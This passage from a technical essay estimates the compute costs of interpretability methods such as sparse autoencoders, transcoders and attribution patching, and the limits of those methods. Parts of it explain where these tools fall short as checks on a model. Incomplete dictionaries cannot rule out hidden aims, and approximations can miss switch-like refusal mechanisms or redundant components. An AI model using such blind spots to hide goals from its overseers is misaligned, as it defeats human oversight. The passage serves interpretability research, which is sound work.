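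Training a separate transcoder for each layer of the 9B model would take about one-eleventh as much compute as training a CLT with the same total number of features. Comparing the two at equal training compute is more useful, because Ameisen and colleagues found that a CLT needs far fewer features to reach the same performance. At equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Once the CLT is trained, tracing a prompt takes little compute, roughly one backward pass through the model for each active feature. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per token would take somewhat less than 10¹⁵ FLOPs on Gemma 2 9B, about half as much as the probe.

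Anthropic's runs were larger than those estimated for Gemma. The biggest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. The paper does not give the model's width or depth, so the compute used can only be guessed. If both matched Gemma 2 9B's, the formula would give about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than three times the total for Gemma Scope.

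### Storing activations and labelling features

Reusing activations requires somewhere to keep them. Each number takes four bytes at the precision Lieberum and colleagues used, so 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9B model fill

(8 × 10⁹) × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or about 100 tebibytes. They put the figure for all layers and places in the 2B and 9B models at about 17 pebibytes (PiB), and the whole project stored about 20 PiB, which Google DeepMind compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than computing them once more. Storage also made it easier to retrain SAEs with new settings. But disks must be fast as well as large, since training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second.

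The next collection needed about five times as much storage. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced SAEs and transcoders for all sizes of the Gemma 3 models, reports approximately 110 petabytes of data and over a trillion trained parameters. It doesn't give a total in FLOPs, so nobody outside the company can compare the two projects as shares of training compute.

Smaller groups can compress the activations they store. Draye and colleagues cut theirs from about 20 terabytes to around 4 for their run, mainly by storing each number in eight bits, which introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

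After training comes labelling. A common procedure shows a language model some texts on which a feature is active and some on which it is not, and asks for a description. It then tests the description by asking a model to predict from it which other texts activate the feature. The cost is roughly

labelling cost ≈ 2 × labeller's parameters × tokens per feature × number of features.

If the labeller uses 100 billion parameters per token and processes 10,000 tokens for each feature, labelling takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per feature. That is about as much as Gemma Scope used to train each feature, so labelling all 30 million would double the total compute. A labeller a tenth of the size would add only 10%, but might miss subtler patterns.

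Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 and looked for descriptions of the features. A good description should cover the texts that activate a feature and exclude the texts that don't. Checking the second requirement with GPT-4 as the judge took an extremely large amount of compute, so they mostly used a method that needs much less and describes a feature as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. They acknowledge that it can capture only very simple patterns. When they replaced the SAE's feature strengths in GPT-2 small with the values these descriptions predicted, most of what the SAE had reconstructed remained unexplained. Because they used the simpler method, it is unclear how much of this failure came from the features and how much from the descriptions.

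Gao and colleagues also tested whether single SAE features could predict 61 properties they had chosen, such as the sentiment of a text. They say this test has the advantage of needing little compute, but that its strong assumptions about which features are natural are a major limitation.

### How the denominator changes the share

Gemma Scope's total compute as a share of training compute depends on which models the comparison includes. Google DeepMind's figure of 15% uses only the 9B model, although the collection covers three models. The largest, 27B, has 27.2 billion parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training all three models took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and Gemma Scope's total is 2.6% of that.

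The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, because the 27B model accounts for more than 80% of the combined training compute, but Gemma Scope covers only three of its 46 layers. Dividing by the training compute of the two models it covers in full gives 14%.

Google DeepMind's 15% figure also excludes the compute used to run the larger model that the 9B model learned from. Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher had about 27 billion parameters, as *Gemma 2* suggests, running it on 8 trillion tokens took 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly as much as training the 9B model. Including the teacher's compute would roughly halve the share.

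The denominators are far larger for current frontier models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Anthropic has said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including post-training. A commenter replied that the statement covers most of this year's Claude models and that the largest may have used more. The research organisation Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Grok 4 dates from mid-2025, so developers may have completed larger runs since.

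| Denominator | Training compute (FLOPs) | Gemma Scope as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1 × 10²² | 212% |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 × 10²³ | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with an estimate for its teacher | 8.8 × 10²³ | 7.6% |
| All three Gemma 2 models | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6% |
| A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.07% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.01% |

The last two rows show that a frontier developer could pay for another Gemma Scope without much sacrifice. They do not show what it would cost to study a frontier model equally well, since a larger model has wider activations and more layers. We can estimate that by using a standard approximation, in which a transformer has about 12 × L × d² parameters. If D is the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens for each SAE, then training one SAE with M features at every layer has a share of

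(12 × d × M × T × L) / (6 × 12 × L × d² × D) = (M × T) / (6 × d × D).

The number of layers cancels out of the share. With dictionaries of a fixed size, the share falls as models get wider and train on more text. For a hypothetical model with d = 16,384 and 50 trillion training tokens, training an SAE with 131,072 features at every layer, each on 8 billion tokens, would take about 0.02% of the model's training compute. With 10 million features and 100 billion tokens per SAE, it would take about 20%, so the share here depends far more on the thoroughness of the search than on the method.

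The share also depends on how long the model was trained. *Gemma 2* reports that the 2B and 9B models were trained on more than 50 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, which is the number that gives the best model for a fixed training budget. If Google had trained the 9B model on a fiftieth of the text, the CLT whose compute Ameisen and colleagues estimated would have come to about 78% of training compute instead of 1.6%. A low share can therefore reflect an unusually long training run, and doesn't show on its own that a method is efficient.

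Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a fixed interpretability compute budget would shrink by about 80% a year as a share of training compute, even if the team's methods remained as informative as before.

### Scaling laws and the cost of finding every feature

How much would a thorough search take? Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, give a partial answer. They relate the compute spent on an SAE to its reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted one for GPT-4:

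L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the SAE's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. L is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so an L of 1 would mean the SAE had learned nothing useful.

At C = 10⁻⁵, a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an error of about 0.24. Using ten times as much compute reduces the second term by 18%, and halving that term takes about 3,800 times as much. If the trend continued to C = 1, a single-layer SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would still have an error of about 0.15. This figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, so it illustrates how slowly error falls as compute increases and is not a forecast.

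The constant 0.09 is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect any to remain. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, and note that unstructured noise could explain part of the pattern. If some of the remaining error is meaningful structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture, using more compute with the same method would not recover it.

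Gao and colleagues think this kind of law is arguably the wrong guide, because researchers want good features and low reconstruction error is only a proxy for them. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this required grew roughly as M^0.65, where M is the number of features. Compute is proportional to features times tokens, so it grew roughly as M^1.65, and ten times as many features took about 45 times as much compute. Larger language models also needed more features to reach the same error.

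OpenAI's biggest SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width. If it were 10,000, training the SAE would have taken 7.7 × 10²² FLOPs with ordinary code and perhaps 1.3 × 10²² with sparse kernels, which is comparable to all of Gemma Scope. That would be between 0.06% and 0.4% of GPT-4's training compute, using a common outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. When the team replaced the real activations at the SAE's layer with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

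After training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model took. They called this untenable and said the field must find far more efficient algorithms.

Anthropic did not disclose Sonnet's size, so nobody outside the company can check this claim directly, but the figures for Gemma 2 9B show how it could be true. Training an SAE with 131,072 features at each of the 42 layers, on 8 billion tokens, takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 0.4% of the model's training compute. With a hundred times as many features per layer and the same amount of text, the share would rise to 43%. If the text also had to grow as M^0.65, where M is the number of features, as it did for GPT-4, the compute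 would rise by a factor of about 2,000, to 8.5 times the model's training compute.

SAEs need more text because some features are rare. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the larger the dictionary needed to give it its own feature. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear only about eight times in 8 billion, which gives an SAE little to learn from. Some of the behaviours that matter most for safety might be just as rare in ordinary text.

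Several things weaken the conclusion. Sparse kernels alone could reduce the 8.5 in the example to about 1.4. Training also wastes less compute on dead features than it did. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE on Sonnet were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, while Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE. Templeton and colleagues also wondered whether "all the features" is the right way to frame the goal. An investigator studying how a model decides to refuse a request, for example, needs the features involved in refusal but not most of the others.

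The claim is stronger when the aim is to rule something out. To conclude that a model has no hidden aim because no SAE feature represents one, researchers would need to be confident that the dictionary was complete. By these estimates, nobody has come close to a complete dictionary for a large model. More compute would help SAEs find rare features, but not features whose form SAEs can't capture.

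### What companies disclose

These figures each describe a single project. Neither Google DeepMind's two announcements nor the papers by Anthropic and OpenAI researchers discussed here give the share of a company's total compute that goes to interpretability. Some omit even the project's own compute. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on certain plots, partly for competitive reasons.

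OpenAI made the best-known public promise about compute for safety. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Interpretability was only one part of the team's work. The pledge was also fixed at the 2023 level. If OpenAI's compute had grown fivefold a year, as frontier training runs have, the pledged amount would have equaled 4% of its compute in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025.

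In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The SAEs on GPT-4 came from this team's interpretability group. Gao and colleagues report that limited compute forced them to stop training the largest one while its error was still improving.

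## Cheap approximations to causal experiments

Activation patching tests what a network does with its activations, whereas probes and SAEs describe what those activations contain. The compute it takes depends on how finely a researcher divides the network. For one pair of prompts, the researcher runs the model once on each and saves the activations from the second (often called the corrupted prompt). Patching each component then takes one more forward pass, which shows how much the patch changes the score M, such as the gap between "Mary" and "John". GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 156 components, so a full sweep takes 158 passes. Each pair of prompts needs its own sweep, so a study of 100 pairs takes 15,800 passes.

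Researchers who want to know which components pass information to which have to patch edges, where an edge is one component's contribution to a later component's input. Patching an edge changes what that later component receives, while all the others still receive the original. Attention heads have three inputs to patch. A head computes a query for the token it is working on, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. The softmax function turns the dot products of the query with the keys into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to add up the values. If we count every route into a later head's query, key or value, a later MLP or the final output, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

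Single neurons at single token positions are even more numerous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion of them for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. The table compares Chinchilla on this prompt with GPT-2 small on the 14-token sentence about John and Mary, leaving out the first two passes.

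| Unit to patch | GPT-2 small, passes | GPT-2 small, FLOPs | Chinchilla, passes | Chinchilla, FLOPs | Share of Chinchilla's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 156 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 5,200 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% |
| Edges | 32,491 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 40 million | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1% |
| Neurons at each token | 516,096 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 66% |

Patching whole heads and MLPs exactly is feasible even on Chinchilla. Patching each of its neurons on a single prompt would take two-thirds as much compute as training the model. Skipping the layers and tokens that a patch cannot affect would cut the compute by about a factor of four, but most studies need many prompts.

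### One gradient for all components

Attribution patching replaces the billions of passes with a calculation from calculus. Let a_clean be a component's activation on the first prompt, a_corrupt its activation on the second, and δ the difference a_corrupt − a_clean. A Taylor expansion writes the patched score in terms of derivatives at the starting point:

M(a_clean + δ) = M(a_clean) + δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + …

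H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching drops everything from H onward, which leaves

effect ≈ (a_corrupt − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a.

The effect here is the patched score minus the normal one, so a patch that lowers M has a negative effect.

One forward pass gives a_clean and another gives a_corrupt. A single backward pass then gives ∂M/∂a for every activation in the network, using backpropagation as in training. This pass doesn't need parameter gradients, so it takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The total compute is about that of three forward passes, regardless of the number of components. For the Chinchilla prompt, that is 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, about a billionth of what the neuron sweep would take.

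The estimate is good when M changes almost linearly between the two activations, which is more likely for a small component such as a neuron than for a whole layer. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much compute it took to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by exact patching. Attribution patching did much better than the other shortcuts they tried, such as patching components in groups. It did only somewhat worse on two unrelated snippets of text than on carefully matched prompts.

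Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then running exact patching on the components with the largest estimates. The second step catches false positives, but it misses important components whose estimates are close to zero because it never tests them.

### A saturated attention weight

Attention weights can produce this kind of false negative. If only one key changes, softmax reduces to a function of a single score s:

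w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose that on the first prompt a head puts a weight of 0.999 on some token, which corresponds to a score of 6.91. Patching the key lowers the score to −2.20 and the weight to 0.1, a change of −0.899, so the head almost stops attending to the token.

The slope of the curve is w(1 − w), which at the start is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The score changes by −9.10, so the linear estimate is −9.10 × 0.001, or about −0.009, which is too small by a factor of about 100. The weight is saturated: it lies on the flat part of the curve, where small changes in the score make almost no difference. The gradient there does not reflect the steep part further down.

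Starting from the other prompt gives a very different estimate. At a weight of 0.1 the slope is 0.09, so the estimated increase is 0.82, close to the true 0.899. Both sets of activations are already available, so a second backward pass would catch this case. It would miss a complete switch from 0.999 to 0.001, because the curve is flat at both ends. The estimated change from either side is 0.014, while the true change is 0.998.

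### The repairs and what they cost

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it gets the change in the weight exactly right. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation, a second kind of false negative. Suppose a component raises M by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the real value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 2.0.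 For Chinchilla this means 80 more backward passes, or about half that if the code reuses intermediate results. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the need for this correction.

Another fix, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. In the example, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of −0.909. Researchers usually interpolate between the two prompts' input vectors, which takes about five times as much compute as a single gradient and still estimates the effects of all components at once. Interpolating each layer's activations separately multiplies the compute by the number of layers.

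Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add back the term ½ δᵀHδ. In the example, this moves the estimate only from −0.009 to −0.050, because the curve is still almost flat where the method measures its curvature. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.95. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step one. An exact patch of the same head takes one forward pass, so by this count measuring the effect would take less compute than correcting the estimate.

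| Method | Estimated change in the weight | Compute beyond the first two forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.899 | One forward pass per component |
| Attribution patching | −0.009 | One backward pass for all components |
| With second-order term | −0.050 | Two backward passes per component |
| Second-order in five steps | −0.95 | Ten backward passes per component |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −0.909 | About five forward and backward passes for all components |
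| AtP\*, attention repair only | −0.899 | One backward pass and less than two forward passes for all components |

Fixing an approximation can also add new blind spots. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from an older method for explaining image classifiers and other networks, and uses the same amount of compute. On the two-name task, this raised the correlation between the estimated and exact effects of MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. Part of the improvement comes from treating the normalisation factors and attention weights as constants, as attribution graphs built on transcoders also do. With attention weights held constant, a component that matters only because it changes where a later head attends would get no credit.

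### Searching for circuits

According to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), automated circuit discovery (ACDC) finds a circuit by starting from the full graph of components and edges, testing edges by activation patching, and pruning those that do not affect the task. Each test takes another forward pass, so searching GPT-2 small requires tens of thousands of forward passes per prompt.

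The same paper introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's effect at once. It multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient of M with respect to the later component's input. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still treats EAP-IG as the state of the art among methods that rely on interventions.

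Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four tasks. For each method they built circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges upward. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the second prompt and computed

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(full model) − M(nothing)),

where "nothing" means a model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The score in the table is the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The two-name columns use the task about John and Mary. Qwen 2.5 has half a billion parameters and Llama 3.1 has 8 billion.

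| Method | GPT-2 small, two names | Qwen 2.5, two names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | Llama 3.1, two names | Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

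The low-compute methods do well, and on Qwen they beat the exact measurements they approximate. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP scored 0.73, the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, and exact patching scored 0.28. One explanation is that exact patching ran on fewer examples because it took so long, in which case the extra examples may have more than made up for the other methods' lower precision.

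Mueller and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that exact patching tests each edge alone and so may not predict what happens when hundreds of edges change together. But EAP has the same limitation, and a method that learns which edges to keep by considering many at once did not perform best either.

The dashes in the table mark models on which exact edge patching took too long to run. Researchers can't check the estimates against exact edge effects on those models, and they have to rely on the estimates more as models get larger. Scores are also much worse on the hard science questions than on the two-name task. Researchers have worked on the two-name task for years, so good results on it may be weak evidence about less familiar behaviours.

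### How close the estimates are

A circuit can score well even if the estimates for individual components are inaccurate. Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching on the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination.

The errors were 15% to 22% on the two-name task and 42% to 69% on factual recall. This may be partly because the two-name task swapped one name for another, while the factual recall task put in a random word. The five-step correction also helped much less with factual recall. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the error from 20% to 4% on the two-name task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall.

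Even with errors of this size, the estimates can often identify most of the right components. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads. But it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th, so a researcher who used exact patching only on the top 20 estimates would have missed it. In the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, this head copies information about each token to the next one, which helps later heads detect that a name has appeared before.

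Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the nonlinear function at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the local function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that correcting one step, as AtP\* does for attention, will often not be enough, although they did not test AtP\*.

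*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) builds on the observation that, on a given prompt, the errors in attribution patching's estimates have the same sign for many components. The method exactly patches 256 neurons per layer, made up of a representative sample and the neurons with the largest estimates. It then uses the median error in the sample to correct the estimate for every unpatched neuron. On Gemma 2 9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same running time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. It also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, where the 256 patches covered about 1% of a layer's neurons.

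The shared sign matters. When Zhang and colleagues took the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates instead of a representative sample, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Errors in the components that look most important are poor predictors of errors in the others. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less dependable. They cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% for one model on the two-name task.

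### Components that work together

Even a perfect estimate of every single effect can leave out a mechanism. Suppose two heads each carry the same information, and either is enough for the right answer. With a and b standing for the heads' outputs, each 1 when the head is working and 0 when it isn't, let

M = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

When both heads work, M is 1. Patching either head to 0 leaves M at 1, so each has an exact effect of zero, but patching both drops M to 0. The gradient of M with respect to a is 1 − b, which is also zero, so attribution patching predicts no change even for the joint patch. It estimates any joint effect as the sum of the single effects, which ignores interactions between components.

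Testing pairs of components would reveal this particular mechanism. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs, which is manageable, but a mechanism with three backups would require testing groups of four. The circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* describes has 26 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of the model's 144 heads. No one can test them all, so the question is whether an algorithm could find the right group without doing so.

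In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that two circuit-finding problems are NP-hard for networks made only of MLP layers with ReLU. The first is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. The second requires the circuit to match the network on every possible input. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

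The proof uses cliques, which are groups of points in a graph where every point is connected to every other. Finding large cliques is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues turn any graph into a network with one neuron for each point, one for each connection and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of k points, so a clique of three points gives a circuit of eight neurons. Any algorithm that quickly found small circuits in every network would also quickly find cliques in every graph.

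Finding a circuit remains hard even when the search is limited to small ones. Checking every group of k neurons out of n takes roughly n^k steps, and Adolfi and colleagues showed, under a second widely held assumption, that no algorithm can keep k out of the exponent of n. They also showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, or within a fixed number of neurons of it. An efficient algorithm also can't give the right answer in all but a small number of cases, or with high probability on every input. The theorems leave open whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

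### What worst-case results mean for trained networks

Adolfi and colleagues conclude that basic circuit-finding questions become infeasible to answer reliably as networks grow. Their theorems support this as a claim about all possible networks, but the networks in the proof encode arbitrary graphs, and nobody has shown that training produces similar ones. Engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems in scheduling and chip design, because real instances often have structure that algorithms can exploit. Researchers also don't need the smallest possible circuit, and they usually accept one that reproduces most of a behaviour.

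The theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, so any fast method must fail on some networks or depend on some special property of the ones it works on. Attribution patching depends on M being close to linear and on effects roughly adding up. More compute cannot establish either property in general, so researchers have to check both on the networks they study. Adolfi and colleagues similarly recommend looking for methods that exploit known structure. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

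### Which causal hypotheses the estimate misses

Attribution patching is likely to miss some mechanisms more than others, especially switches that are fully on or off, components that back one another up, and components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head pushes a later attention weight close to 1 whenever a request looks harmful, and the model refuses as a result. Removing the head could change the answer completely, yet attribution patching might estimate its effect as near zero. A component that makes a refusal slightly more or less likely would be easier to find.

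Efforts to improve circuit scores could make this worse. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, one of the most successful teams discarded edges whose estimated effect was positive in some samples and negative in others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the filtering may have made circuits behave more like the full model by suppressing strong but inconsistent components. Some inconsistent edges are noise, but others may belong to conditional mechanisms, whose components do different things in different contexts.

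One exact patch can test a suspected switch, and three can test a suspected pair of backups. The estimates introduce bias when researchers use them to decide what to suspect. Patching a random sample of low-ranked components partly checks for this bias. If 300 of them show no large effect, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-ranked components have one. But 1% of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron positions is 27 million, and a mechanism might need only a few. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of the remaining components and use statistics to bound the largest effect the search could have missed. This covers far more components per forward pass, but it again assumes that effects roughly add up, so it works least well for components that back one another up.

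## The assumption that features are directions

Attribution patching works when causal effects roughly add up. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs depend on a similar assumption, that a network stores features as directions in activation space. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, and acknowledged that it "isn't a trivial claim".

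Smith's *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) introduced the distinction between the strong form of this assumption, which covers all features, and the weak form, which covers only some. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought that considerable evidence supported the weak form but that the strong form was much more speculative. Finding many more linear features would, in Smith's view, do little to confirm the strong form.

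In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguished between features being one-dimensional and features behaving linearly. Features behave linearly if their vectors add when they occur together and each vector gets longer as its feature gets stronger. A feature that needs several dimensions can still meet both conditions. Olah expected most existing work to adapt easily to such features, but thought researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add and scale this way.

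### What a direction makes cheap

Directions are easy to find because they have few parameters to fit. On Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, a linear probe has 3,584 weights and a constant. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has about 3.6 million weights, so it usually needs more labelled examples and can memorise them more easily.

Measuring a feature with a direction takes one dot product per token, or about 7,200 FLOPs, while the probe with the hidden layer takes about 7.2 million. The difference hardly matters for a single feature. For a million features, the dot products would add about 40% to the compute of a forward pass, while the larger probes would take nearly as much compute as 400 forward passes.

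Changing the feature is easy too, because the direction can serve as a steering vector. A nonlinear probe gives no single vector to add, so the researcher has to search for an activation that produces the desired reading, usually by following the probe's gradient over several steps.

Treating a feature as a direction also helps explain where the feature came from. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that any linear reading of the residual stream splits into one contribution per component. If an attention head contributes 3 to a reading and an MLP contributes −1, the total is 2. If the property were instead the square of that reading, the total would be 4, but the separate contributions would be 9 and 1, which add up to 10. The difference of −6 comes from the two components acting together, so it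 can't be assigned to either one. A network with dozens of layers has many such joint terms, and there is no simple way to divide them among the components.

### How many papers rely on it

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers on Google Scholar that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025. Three date from before 2022 and use it in other senses, such as the idea that people picture numbers along a line. The number of new papers rose from 2 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

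Lee and colleagues also sorted about 70 papers by how they use the hypothesis. About 40 assume it to justify tools such as linear probes, SAEs and steering vectors. Six report counterexamples.

Most of the 40 papers use the assumption to study something else, so they add little evidence about whether it is true. One of them, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), questions the assumption at length. A fairer comparison is between the six papers that report counterexamples and the 11 that report supporting examples. Only one paper in the classification investigates when linear representations arise and when they don't.

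The survey's selection also limits what the counts can show. Lee and colleagues chose to include only papers that frame their contribution around the hypothesis, which left out influential older work such as a 2019 study by Hewitt and Manning, in which a linear probe recovered distances in the syntax trees of sentences. Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to keep it from learning to parse sentences by itself, and they were not defending a hypothesis about linearity. The survey could also have missed papers that found nonlinear structure without using the phrase, and it cannot count linear analyses that failed and went unpublished. The counts do show that the assumption spread very quickly and that few of the papers that invoke it were designed to test it.

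Smith worried that research plans can depend on the strong form even if nobody involved would defend it. One such plan is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. If the list contains only directions, the check misses anything the model stores in another way. Smith also suggested that some knowledge may have no explicit representation. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because of many small heuristics combined, even though no part of the program represents the rule.

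### A claim that counterexamples cannot refute

One good example is enough to prove the weak form, but counterexamples can't disprove it because, as Lee and colleagues note, its defenders can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some" features. The strong form can be disproved, and it faces counterexamples. For instance, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, showed a model using circular representations for modular addition.

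The weak form is therefore almost certainly true, but it gives little help in studying a particular feature, because linearity in one case is poor evidence of linearity in another. The survey cites GloVe, an early method for turning words into vectors. Adding and subtracting its vectors solved 75% of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") on one test, but less than 30% on a larger one. In two language models, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, while the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. The difference is probably due to how often the paired names occur together in the training text. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers have checked.

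Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linearity should name a model M, a location l inside it, a feature f and a dataset D. With h(x) for the activation at l on input x, the feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average over D of loss(W h(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where the loss measures how far the linear prediction is from the true value, and ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. A separate claim, that the model uses the representation, requires an intervention: changing the activation has to change the output in the way the feature predicts.

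For example, one might claim that layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B linearly represents the sentiment of film reviews in a given collection, with at most 5% errors. If the best linear probe misclassifies 12% of the reviews, the claim is false, regardless of the results at other layers or in other models. The choice of ε, here 5%, is somewhat arbitrary, and a long list of such local claims would not add up to a theory, but anyone who needs one of them can test whether it is false.

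Such a test also takes little compute, and repeating it with a nonlinear probe adds almost none. Lee and colleagues warn that researchers who do not try nonlinear alternatives cannot rule out that those would have worked better. Lack of compute does not explain why researchers leave out the comparison for features that someone can name and label.

### Reasons to expect directions

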